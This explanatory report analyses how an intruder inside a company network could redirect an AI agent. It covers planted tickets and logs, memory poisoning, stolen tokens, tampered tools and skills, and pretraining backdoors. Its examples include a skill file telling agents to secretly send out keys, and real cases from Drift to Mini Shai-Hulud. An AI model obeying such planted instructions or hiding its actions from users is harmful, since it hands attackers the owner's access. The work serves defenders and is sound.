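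The definition therefore leaves out most of what a hidden intruder would do with an agent. This may not matter much if the company's ordinary incident process covers the rest. But the server's records may look the same in all three cases, so nobody can apply the definition until they know why the agent acted. A company that classifies an unexplained action as a control incident too early could stop looking for the intruder who caused it.

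### A formal definition of a secure action

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, offer a way to state such distinctions exactly. Their starting point is that the same action can be legitimate or an attack depending on its context. They describe the context at step t with six variables:

C_t = (p, Tr_t−1, M_t, E_t, S_auth,t, G)

| Variable | Meaning | Example at Tarnbrook |
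|---|---|---|
| p | The user's prompt | An administrator's request for a repair |
| Tr_t−1 | The actions and observations so far | Commands already run and their results |
| M_t | Memory that lasts across tasks | Notes from earlier repairs |
| E_t | The state of outside systems | Settings on the 300 servers |
| S_auth,t | Sources authenticated at that moment | Staff who are signed in |
| G | Which sources may access or influence which others | Access rights in the company's directory |

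Five functions supply what a defender would need to know. I identifies the inputs that acted as instructions for an action, and L gives the source of each input. H_p extracts the objective, o₀, from the prompt. H_Tr equals 1 if the run so far serves that objective and 0 otherwise, and H_a does the same for a single action. The paper calls these functions oracles because they are ideals that real systems can only approximate. For example, nobody yet has a reliable way to compute I, since that means working out which pieces of text caused a model to act.

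An action is secure if it meets four conditions:

1. Task alignment: o₀ is a permitted objective, and H_Tr = 1.
2. Action alignment: H_a = 1.
3. Source authorisation: every source of the instructions is in S_auth,t, or H_a = 1.
4. Data isolation: G permits every flow of information from its source to its destination.

The paper uses these terms to define indirect prompt injection as a case where an instruction comes from outside S_auth,t and H_a = 0. An online recipe that tells a cooking agent to bake at 350°F is an outside instruction, but it isn't an attack because baking serves the task. In a confused deputy case, G gives the agent access to a resource but denies it to the user who gave the order. If an agent pursues a goal of its own, the instruction comes from the agent itself, which has no authority to set objectives. The paper reviews 87 others and finds that the documented attacks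 all violate at least one of the four properties, though it doesn't claim that the list is complete.

As written, however, the third condition is redundant, because the second already requires H_a = 1 and the third holds whenever H_a = 1. This conflicts with one of the paper's own examples, in which a user asks for dinner ingredients and text on the recipe site tells the agent which stored payment card to use. The paper calls this a violation even though the purchase serves the task, but its formula classes it as secure. Deleting the exception would make every use of a recipe a violation. A better repair would have to record which choices the user has left to outside sources, but users rarely specify this.

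Stolen accounts are a more serious problem for Tarnbrook because the framework assumes that authentication and access control work. An intruder who signs in with an administrator's password belongs to S_auth,t, and o₀ then comes from the intruder's request. If the real administrator could have made that request and the agent carries it out faithfully, all four conditions hold and the action counts as secure. This case is realistic because intruders who stay in a network for a long time often prefer to use real accounts.

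### Attackers who already hold the host

Several papers explicitly exclude attackers who control the host. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) excludes a compromised host because it relies on the host to isolate the agent. *Sandlock* (2026) excludes privileged local attackers. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) excludes attackers who have direct access to the host or who control both the agent and its defences.

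Li gives the clearest reason for such exclusions. An attack that starts with administrator access "demonstrates a conventional access-control failure", which is not the failure Li wants to study. Goel similarly focuses on risks from the agent's design and sets aside flaws in the systems around it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) leaves the host's integrity to complementary protections. There is also a practical reason for these exclusions, because an attacker who controls the system a software defence runs on can usually switch the defence off.

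These are good reasons for a researcher, because if an experiment gave the attacker every privilege from the start, it would be hard to tell what the agent had added. They are less helpful to a company that may already have an intruder, and Li's reason doesn't cover intruders with partial access. An intruder who administers one of Tarnbrook's servers has defeated an access control, but if that server sends its logs to an agent with rights on the other 299, the agent may greatly extend the intruder's reach.

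Persistent intruders have also reached the kinds of components that these models trust. Velvet Ant's altered login programs, for example, captured passwords, while *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes secret storage and credential issuing in an agent's trusted computing base. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) considers hijacked agents the most dangerous threat on supercomputers, partly because existing authentication blocks openly malicious agents. That reasoning fails if an intruder has altered the authentication.

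Some threat models include an attacker who controls the systems the agent runs on. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) distinguishes an outsider who can only craft inputs, a neighbour on the same cloud hardware, a malicious infrastructure operator, and a compromised agent that works with others. The infrastructure operator controls the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system designed to withstand an operator who also controls the host's operating system, network and storage. Fire Ant had a similar position because it worked from virtualisation hosts.

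Both papers rely on confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a virtual machine's memory from the software beneath it. The hardware can also produce a signed measurement of the code it has loaded. In a procedure called attestation, a remote checker compares this measurement with the expected value before releasing any secrets. If this worked as intended, an intruder on Tarnbrook's virtualisation host could not read the agent's access tokens from memory, and could not replace its code without being detected.

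Attestation shows which code is running, but Forough and colleagues stress that it can't show whether the text the agent reads is trustworthy. An intruder could still mislead the agent by filing a ticket. Attestation also doesn't protect against code that was corrupted before the hardware measured it. This matters in a network that is already compromised, because the software for a new agent may pass through a machine the intruder controls. Bodea and colleagues check each component before use, but then assume it keeps behaving as measured and don't defend against later compromise.

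| Source | What the attacker controls | What is trusted | What is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel | Prompts, repository content and outside data | The agent's code and the infrastructure | Software flaws, attacks on training, hardware attacks |
| Li | Files, logs, tool descriptions and outputs, shared storage, other agents | The scheduler, the cluster's control systems and monitoring | Administrator access, changes to the model, compromise of the kernel or hypervisor |
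| Zhao and colleagues | The agent's process, poisoned dependencies and tool outputs | Hardware isolation, a minimal kernel, cryptography and the management plane | No separate list, but the guarantees depend on the trusted parts |
| *Taming OpenClaw* | Plugins, package repositories and external tools | Host authentication and the trusted computing base | Access to the model's internal workings |
| Pistillo and colleagues | No outside attacker; the agent misuses its own access | No list, though the remedies rely on testing and monitoring | No list |
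| Bodea and colleagues | Hypervisor, host operating system, drivers, network and storage | Confidential hardware, Omega's own runtime and validated components | Later compromise of validated components; physical, side-channel and denial-of-service attacks |
| Forough and colleagues, infrastructure operator | Hypervisor, cloud management and hardware configuration | The hardware's root of trust, the measured code, cryptography and the checker | Prompt injection, denial of service, misuse of data after it leaves the protected area |

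Confidential computing is mostly meant to protect cloud customers from a provider they don't trust. Someone on the customer's side still has to decide which code to approve and run the checker correctly, and at Tarnbrook the intruder may be on that side.

These models also largely leave out how long an attack lasts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) separates one-off attackers from those who run a sustained campaign. But its attackers start as outsiders, users with limited access or suppliers, and none of these quite describes someone who has spent months taking over internal systems. Testing has a similar gap. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies with public code or data and 11 benchmarks, and found that most of the evidence concerns attacks through prompts, memory and tools. Persistent and long-running threats received less attention,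 at least among the studies they selected.

Tarnbrook could therefore write a separate threat model for each position its intruder might hold. If the intruder can only file tickets or write logs, the work of Goel and Li applies fairly directly. If the intruder controls the agent's host, a sandbox on that host offers little assurance, and confidential hardware would protect only part of the system. If the intruder controls the directory or the account that approves changes, none of the designs in the table offers much assurance, because each needs someone trustworthy to set the rules or approve the code.

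## How could an intruder who is already inside redirect an agent?

An intruder can redirect an agent by changing what it reads, what it remembers, the tools it uses or the model it runs on. An intruder can also steal the agent's credentials and act as the agent. Researchers have shown that each of these methods can work, but mostly by testing attackers who started outside the network.

| Route | Access the intruder needs | What the agent then does | How long the effect can last |
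|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The ability to write something the agent reads, such as a ticket or a log | Carries out the planted instruction with its own permissions | Usually one task, but again whenever the agent rereads the text |
| Stored state | The same, if the agent saves what it reads; otherwise write access to its memory or configuration | Acts on a false note or rule in later tasks | Until someone removes every copy |
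| Credentials | Sight of an access token in a file, log or memory | Nothing, because the intruder acts in its name | Until the token expires or the company cancels it |
| Tools and software supply | Write access to a tool or to the place it comes from | Calls the tool correctly, but the tool does harm or returns a false result | Until someone replaces the tool |
| Model | Influence over the training data, or control of the stored model | Behaves normally until a trigger appears | As long as the company uses the model |

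### Why a language model makes a confused deputy

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so the database can never run the data as a command.

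A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whether that text came from the agent's owner or from a stranger. Developers can label some text as data, or train the model to give the owner's instructions priority. These measures make the model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, but they don't eliminate the risk, because all the text still arrives through the same channel.

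David C therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whether the requester is authorized, but David C argues that with a language model, developers can only reduce the likelihood of confusion and the damage it causes. In the worst case, an attacker can do anything they could do with direct access to the agent's tools. At Tarnbrook, that access includes administrator rights on 300 servers.

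### Why the insider's position matters

An outsider usually has to reach the agent through a web page or an email, which the agent's software may mark as untrusted. An intruder inside the network can also reach it through internal tickets, logs and documents, which companies usually trust more than the web.

The framework by Siu and colleagues counts signed-in users and system processes as authenticated sources, but not web pages, external files or logged-out users. In their example of a cooking agent, the household's pantry database is authenticated and recipe blogs are not. An intruder who could alter the database would therefore benefit from the agent's trust in it.

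Some developers are stricter about which inputs they trust. The maintainers of OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent, treat every incoming channel except the owner's own direct messages as untrusted, according to *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*. Tarnbrook couldn't easily copy this rule, because its agent exists to act on other people's tickets. An intruder may not even have to hide anything, since a plausible ticket that asks for a harmful change looks like the agent's normal work.

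Researchers have mostly tested hostile content that comes from outside the network, so it is unclear how much advantage an intruder gains from already being inside. That advantage probably depends more on how a company has configured its agent than on which model the agent uses.

### Content the agent reads

The largest body of evidence on planted content comes from public contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to redirect 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of the time. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models, so an attacker doesn't always have to devise a new attack for each target.

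The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recurring contest of this kind that the security company Gray Swan runs with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government centre and several large developers. Newer models resist better. On a Gray Swan test, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Attackers never succeeded in 129 scenarios where the agent used a web browser, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July. The browser result applies to the model inside Anthropic's own software.

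An agent's setting can affect how easily it is redirected as much as the choice of model does. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Opus 5 has since superseded. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts to redirect the model failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

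An intruder who stays for months can make repeated attempts, but this helps less than simple arithmetic suggests. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 78% after about eight attempts, not 200. Some cases must therefore be much harder than others. Failed attempts can also leave traces. David C advises companies to look for failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries.

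Planted content usually stops affecting an agent when the task ends, because the model acts on the text only while it is in the model's context. But the document remains in place and can be read again. If Tarnbrook's agent consults the same maintenance manual for every repair, one altered page could influence it each time until somebody corrects the page.

### What the agent remembers

Planted content lasts longer if the agent saves it. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how false information in memory can persist across tasks and distort later reasoning. Siu and colleagues give the example of a document stating that a user has temporary administrator rights. The agent stores this as a fact and grants the user access to a database when the user later asks for it.

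Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested the process in stages. They gave AI assistants documents containing hidden text and checked whether each assistant stored a false memory about its user. In later conversations, without the document, they checked whether the memory was retrieved and whether the assistant acted on it. The simulated attacker could not see the memory or take part in the later conversation. The table gives their May 2026 results for false memories meant to change an agent's actions, in tests where a separate program managed the memory and the later task was related to the false memory.

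| Model | Stored the false memory | Retrieved it later | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

An attack has to pass all three stages, and 3% to 66% of attacks did, depending on the model. On unrelated tasks, the success rate was at most 5%. In those cases, the memory was retrieved at most 18% of the time, and models acted on the retrieved memory at most 17% of the time.

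Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best almost entirely because it rarely stored the false memory. When the agent retrieved a false memory that had been stored, the model acted on it in 60% of cases. This matters for Tarnbrook because an intruder who can write directly to the agent's memory doesn't need the model to store anything.

Prompts that told the assistants not to form memories from outside documents helped in some cases more than others. For memories about the assistant's conversation, the best-tuned prompt cut the storage rate to nearly zero for Claude and Gemini. For Kimi K2.6, the rate was 6.2%, and it rose to 64.6% when Pulipaka and colleagues adapted the attack to the defence.

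*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) reports the newest measurements. The researchers planted one false instruction in something an agent read during its first task, then let the agent carry on with ordinary work. They tested an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna with each of five memory systems. The instruction influenced at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. After the researchers tuned the wording to each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

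In longer sequences of up to 60 tasks, the influence weakened over time in four of the five systems but held steady at about 15% of tasks in the fifth, Letta. Yang and colleagues then repeated the test with memories that already contained about 50 ordinary conversations. The influence reached at most 5.3% of later tasks, and Letta showed no effect. Although the rate per task was low, 45% of runs in a system called Memora still went wrong at least once.

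A false note seems to have the most influence when the agent's memory holds few other entries. This raises the risk for Tarnbrook, whose agent started work with an empty memory when the intruder was already inside. All five systems sometimes copied the false instruction into new entries, so deleting the original note may not remove it.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that storing and retrieving memories more readily helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. It also reports that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory.

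In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) found the same conflict in a live agent. In April they connected OpenClaw to real email, payment and file systems and tested 12 harmful outcomes with four models. Without tampering, the agent carried out the harmful action in 24.6% of cases on average. Planting false memories raised this to 74.4%, and changing the files that define the agent's role and rules raised it to 64.3%.

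Claude Opus 4.6 resisted best, but false memories still raised its attack success rate from 10.0% to 44.2%. When the researchers ensured that the false memory was in place, the rate was 60.0%, which is probably the better guide to what an intruder with write access could achieve. Telling the agents to guard their files cut malicious changes from 87% to 5%, but it also blocked most legitimate updates, which makes an agent's memory much less useful.

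### Where an influence waits and where it takes effect

Memory is only one of the places where an attacker's influence can remain before it takes effect. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, from May 2026, classifies attacks by which of five places holds the influence and by when and where it takes effect.

| Where the influence sits | Example at Tarnbrook | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The current session | The ticket the agent is working on | The end of the session |
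| Long-term memory | A note about an earlier repair | Deleting the note and any copies |
| A skill the agent wrote for itself | A saved repair procedure | Deleting or correcting the procedure |
| A file | Settings that another program reads | Restoring the file |
| A schedule or outside trigger | A nightly maintenance job | Cancelling the job |

The other half of the classification describes how far the effect is from the original contact. The influence may act through the channel it arrived by, either at once or in a later session. It may also act through another channel, reach another person, or take effect in a program outside the agent. Because an influence can move before it takes effect, the classification uses its location when it takes effect.

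The two halves give 25 combinations. According to the paper, earlier research concentrated on two: prompt injection within a single session, and false memories that act in a later session through the same channel. Five combinations are impossible, for example because something that exists only in the current session can't influence the next one. The paper illustrates four more and leaves the other 14 out of scope.

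This position paper does not measure attack rates, leaving that to a later study. It assumes that the attacker has no administrator access to the agent's machine. Its proposed defence, a provenance gate, checks where an action's inputs came from before the action goes ahead.

The classification is still useful without the measurements, because it shows what a company might overlook. Suppose Tarnbrook grows suspicious, switches off its agent and wipes the agent's memory. That would end any influence stored in the memory, but a nightly job the agent set up last month would keep running, because it no longer needs the agent. A test limited to the agent's behaviour within one session would miss both the influence in memory and the nightly job.

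### The agent's credentials

An intruder who steals an agent's access token can act as the agent until the token expires or someone cancels it. Attackers did much the same in 2025 with tokens from Salesloft's Drift chat product. Impersonating the agent this way doesn't redirect it, but stolen credentials can also give an intruder control over other agents.

Zenity Labs, a security research group, showed that hijacking one agent on Amazon's platform for company agents could give an attacker access to others, according to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026). A prompt injection against one publicly accessible agent made it reveal its temporary credentials. By default, those credentials gave broad access to every other agent in the same account and region. The researchers could read private conversations, copy the agents' code and change their long-term memory.

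The October report shows that the attack was possible, but it gives no success rate, so its reliability is unknown. The broad default permissions contributed more to the damage than the model's vulnerability to manipulation. With narrower permissions, the same mistake would have exposed only one agent.

The demonstration also combined routes, using planted content to expose credentials and the credentials to reach stored memory. In *From Thinker to Society*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the most dangerous threats to agents often arise where components meet, and that studies of single components tend to miss them. The published success rates for separate routes may therefore understate what an attacker could do by combining them.

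### Tools and software supply

An agent can do everything right and still cause harm if an attacker has altered one of its tools. Siu and colleagues describe a shopping agent that places a legitimate order through a corrupted tool. The tool sends the goods to the attacker's address and returns a false confirmation, so the agent plans its next steps as if the order had gone through as intended.

To alter a tool at Tarnbrook, an intruder would need write access to the place where the company keeps its deployment tools, or to a supplier's software that the agent loads. The altered tool would affect every task that uses it, even if the company changed the model or cleared the agent's memory, because the fault would be in the tool itself.

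Wang and colleagues tested this route on OpenClaw by installing harmful skills, which raised the average rate of harmful actions from 24.6% to 68.3%. With the skills installed, the rate ranged from 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 88.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The strongest of the three defences they tried on Sonnet 4.5 still left a rate of 63.8%. Code inside a skill runs directly on the computer, so a more cautious model offers only limited protection.

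These figures apply to cases where the harmful skill is already installed, so they don't measure how hard it is to install one on a company's system. That may be the main obstacle for an outsider, but an intruder who has spent eight months in the network may have overcome it before the company deployed the agent.

A supplier can also influence an agent without breaking in. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company had used the prompts to combat abuse. The case shows that a service an agent uses for ordinary work can carry instructions the agent's owner never approved. An intruder who controlled the service could send such instructions too.

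### The model itself

A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to influence the model's training or replace the stored model. If Tarnbrook rents its model from a large developer, an intruder in Tarnbrook's network normally can't do either. If Tarnbrook trains its own version on old tickets and repair records, the intruder may be able to alter those records.

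*Malice in Agentland* (2025) is relevant to this second case. Souly and colleagues reported at about the same time that a small number of poisoned documents is enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, and *Malice in Agentland* extends that finding to agents. It also reports that an attacker doesn't need access to the training system. Developers often train later versions of an agent on recordings of it at work, so someone who tampers with the agent's environment can corrupt what the next version learns. The resulting backdoor is hard to remove after deployment.

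A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, examined the earliest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of web text. They trained three small models from scratch, with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the text. The backdoor survived when they then trained the models, using only clean data, to act as agents that run commands on a computer.

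The largest model had 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that could occur naturally on the target's computers. The middle model did so for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%. With a rare trigger that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, the largest model produced the command for only 10.5%.

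These rates favor the attacker because Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 tries at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any try worked. They reason that a working agent meets a trigger many times. Without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they were about as capable overall as clean models. A company that tests such an agent on ordinary tasks would therefore see nothing unusual.

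The increase with model size is worrying, but it comes from three models, all far smaller than the leading ones. The attacker's share of the training text also matters, though some attacks on the largest model still succeeded when poisoned text made up 0.0005% of the total. That is about 500,000 poisoned tokens, or a few novels' worth. It's hard to say whether either result carries over to the largest commercial models, whose developers filter their data and train for much longer.

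This is probably the least likely route for Tarnbrook. The attacker in the study by Hu and colleagues puts text on the public web long before anyone trains the model, and does not need access to the company's network. The risk from an intruder grows if a company trains models on records the intruder can edit.

### Does the intruder need the agent at all?

An intruder with full control of a machine can already read its files, watch its users and run any program, so they seem to have little reason to use an agent, which might misunderstand or refuse an instruction. Velvet Ant, for example, stayed in a network for about ten years by altering ordinary login software.

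This objection is correct in some cases. If the intruder controls the machine that runs Tarnbrook's agent, stealing the agent's tokens is more dependable than trying to mislead its language model, so the model adds no further danger. The published success rates also suggest that misleading an agent is unreliable, and an intruder who has avoided notice for months may not want to risk a series of failed attempts.

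But an intruder who fully controls one machine doesn't necessarily control the rest of the network. Someone who administers one of Tarnbrook's 300 servers could use the agent to reach the other 299, while someone who already administers 290 could gain only ten more. In the Zenity demonstration, the attacker could at first only send text to one public agent.

The agent's actions also look legitimate because they use company-approved tools and come from an account that is supposed to make changes. *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access* (Coker, 2026) describes a technique in which attackers trick agents with fake reports and use the agents' trusted access to get past firewall controls. Tenet, the security company that reported the technique, estimates that half of the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue) are vulnerable. This estimate counts companies that attackers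 could target, not companies they have attacked.

An intruder may also want to control the agent in case they lose their other access. If Tarnbrook resets a stolen password, the intruder loses that account, but a false note in the agent's memory or an altered tool can keep working with nobody signed in. The objection therefore holds for an intruder who already administers all of Tarnbrook's systems and expects to keep that access, but not for one who has a single server or one employee's password.

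## Has a hidden intrusion already been used against AI agents?

Hidden intrusions have already been used against AI agents, although the best-documented case is a theft of an agent's credentials. In 2025 an intruder spent about five months in the systems behind an AI chat agent called Drift, stole its access tokens and used them to copy data from companies that had installed it. Malware has also used coding agents on machines it infected, and has changed the agents' settings so that the malware would start again later. None of the well-documented cases involves an intruder who waited in a company's network for months and then redirected the company's own agent by misleading its model.

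### Salesloft Drift

Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales records and support cases. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held the access tokens for these connections.

Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion begins on 22 March 2025, according to the summary in Salesloft's *Trust Center*. From March to June, the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where developers keep their code. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user, set up automated jobs and explored the Drift and Salesloft applications. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. Salesloft gives no date for that theft. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that the company hadn't explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account, and the later summary doesn't either.

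*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the intruder began using the tokens on 8 August and exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts until at least 18 August. On 9 August the intruder also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google's analysts think the main aim was to collect more credentials, because the intruder searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud keys. Support cases are a good place to find these, since people sometimes paste them in.

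On 20 August, 151 days after the timeline begins, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, and customers had to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed the theft of the email tokens, revoked them, and warned customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, the last date in Mandiant's timeline, and brought it back on 16 September.

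The number of victims is uncertain. Salesloft published no figure, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesloft GitHub Account Compromised Months Before Salesforce Attack* (2025). Austin Larsen, one of the Google analysts, told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". By September only 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). These figures can both be right, because a company counts as confirmed only after it has investigated and decided to go public.

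The damage also varied by company. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) says the company lost mostly business contacts, internal sales records and basic case data. Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce data was untouched but the email connection had exposed one mailbox.

Nothing in the published findings suggests that anyone manipulated Drift's model. The intruder didn't need to talk to the chat agent or plant text for it to read, because the tokens were enough to query Salesforce directly. Salesloft said its AI agents were "not impacted", but it was answering a question about whether they would keep working while Salesforce was disconnected. A program with the same tokens and no language model would have exposed its customers in the same way.

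Drift's customers could not have found the intruder by searching their own networks, because the intruder was at their supplier. Tarnbrook would be in the same position if the vendor of its maintenance agent also stored the agent's tokens.

A later theft hit LiteLLM, a supplier that handles even more credentials. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that forwards requests to several AI providers and so handles the keys for all of them. According to Google Cloud, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility in March 2026 for compromising LiteLLM and several other software projects. The attackers stole cloud keys and GitHub tokens and made money from them through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups.

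### Malware that used the victim's own agent

Many developers run coding agents as command-line tools that can usually read their files and run commands. QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing malware program, exploited this access. Kutscher reports that it checked infected machines for AI command-line tools and used prepared prompts to make them search for configuration files. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) adds that QUIETVAULT was looking for secrets beyond the developer tokens it already stole, and that analysts had seen it in real operations. Two of the other four malware families listed there were still experimental.

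Here a thief used the agent as a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. Neither account gives the number of victims or the share of searches that found something.

The best-described case of this kind is an attack in August 2025 on Nx, a set of tools for building software. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* explains that the attacker exploited a flaw in the project's automated jobs, stole the project's token for publishing packages, and released malicious versions. The malware collected tokens, keys and cryptocurrency wallets from the machines of people who installed these versions, and used Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q to look for sensitive files. Socket called this use of AI tools a novel technique for malware that spreads through software packages.

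QUIETVAULT and the Nx malware may well be the same program. Both stole the same kinds of developer tokens, used AI tools that were already installed, and put the stolen data in public GitHub repositories. Counting them as two independent cases would probably overstate the evidence.

According to Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*, the attackers tried four versions of the malware's prompt, with varying success against Claude and Gemini. When the researcher Paul McCarty tested the attack, the agents sometimes didn't follow their safety rules. These were 2025 models, so the results are a poor guide to how current ones would respond.

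It is hard to judge how much the agents added, because the malware was already running on the machine and could have searched the files itself. A language model can recognise a password in an oddly named file, which a conventional search can miss because it relies on patterns or locations specified in advance. The attackers lost little if an agent refused, since they had other ways to steal credentials.

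Intruders have also used their own AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a case that Mandiant investigated, in which an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, built a group of agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions, and harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours. The traffic came from the victim's own addresses.

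The JADEPUFFER ransomware attack also belongs to this group, and in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face the agent was itself the intruder. None of these cases involved an intruder using the victim's agent. They do suggest that an intruder with a foothold could instead install an agent that has no safety rules to overcome, though it wouldn't have the permissions of the agent the company already runs.

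### Lasting changes to coding agents

A coding agent reads settings and instruction files when it starts work on a project, so anyone who can change those files may be able to influence every later session. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes two flaws its researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One let a project's settings run an attacker's command as soon as the agent opened the project. The other could send the agent's traffic through an attacker's server and expose the developer's keys. Anthropic fixed both, and at that stage the attacks existed only as research.

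A worm called Mini Shai-Hulud did something similar in May 2026. From 11 May onwards, it compromised more than 170 software packages. It changed the settings of Claude Code and of VS Code, a widely used code editor, so that the malware ran again whenever the developer opened either program, even after a restart. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* links the worm to TeamPCP. Check Point Research describe a copycat campaign, Megalodon, that hit more than 5,500 code repositories in one afternoon and changed coding agents in a similar way.

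Google reported a related method in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) describes a credential stealer called DUSTMAKER, which plants or alters files in the project folders that coding assistants use. The group behind it sells the stolen AI credentials to other criminals. SiliconANGLE identifies that group as TeamPCP, so much of the 2026 record may come from one group and its imitators.

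These cases show that intruders have made lasting changes to agent state on real machines. In the two worms, however, the altered settings mainly restarted the malware. The published accounts don't describe a model making different decisions afterwards, as the models did in the memory experiments by Pulipaka, Yang and their colleagues. The nearest equivalent at Tarnbrook would be an intruder adding a malicious program to the maintenance agent's start-up routine. That attack would be serious, but it would also work on software that contains no model.

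The clearest case of real-world manipulation of an agent's memory came from legitimate businesses. Check Point Research reports that Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of instructions hidden in links labelled "Summarize with AI". One click could leave a lasting note in an assistant's memory that the company was a trustworthy source. The companies wanted better recommendations and had not broken into anything, but an intruder might use a similar method to plant false notes.

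Other harmful instructions are in circulation without a confirmed victim. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a skill file that contains instructions for an agent to send keys and tokens to an outside address as "maintenance" and not to mention this to the user. Nobody had flagged the file in nearly two months. It reached a public malware database, but its discovery doesn't show that an agent ever followed the instructions.

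Counts of text planted on the web have the same limit, because they measure attempts and give little indication of how many succeeded. Check Point Research cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 hidden instructions for AI systems, or roughly one for every 78,000 addresses. Some were attempts at sabotage, and others tried to get a product described more favourably. Separate research verified ten cases aimed at committing fraud, destroying data or stealing keys.

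### What each case proves

Some of the most worrying attacks have no confirmed victim. In one test, Check Point's researchers used a Discord chat account with no special privileges to send ordinary messages to an OpenClaw agent. The messages gradually filled the agent's memory with notes that it trusted, until it put the sender's requests ahead of its own rules. It then installed a malicious "update" that gave the researchers control of the machine. The agent had refused the same request before they corrupted its memory.

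This is much closer to what a patient intruder could try at Tarnbrook than anything in the Drift case. Check Point Research describe another test in which a single calendar invitation led Comet, an AI web browser, to give up a user's saved passwords.

| What the evidence proves | Cases | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of credentials | Salesloft Drift (2025); LiteLLM (2026) | Any manipulation of a model |
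| Misuse of an installed agent | QUIETVAULT and Nx (2025), possibly the same malware | How much the agents found that ordinary malware would have missed |
| Lasting manipulation of an agent | Mini Shai-Hulud and Megalodon (2026), through settings; "Summarize with AI" links (2026), through memory | That an intruder changed a company agent's later decisions |
| Laboratory demonstration only | OpenClaw's memory; Comet; Zenity's hijacking of agents on Amazon's platform | Any real victim |

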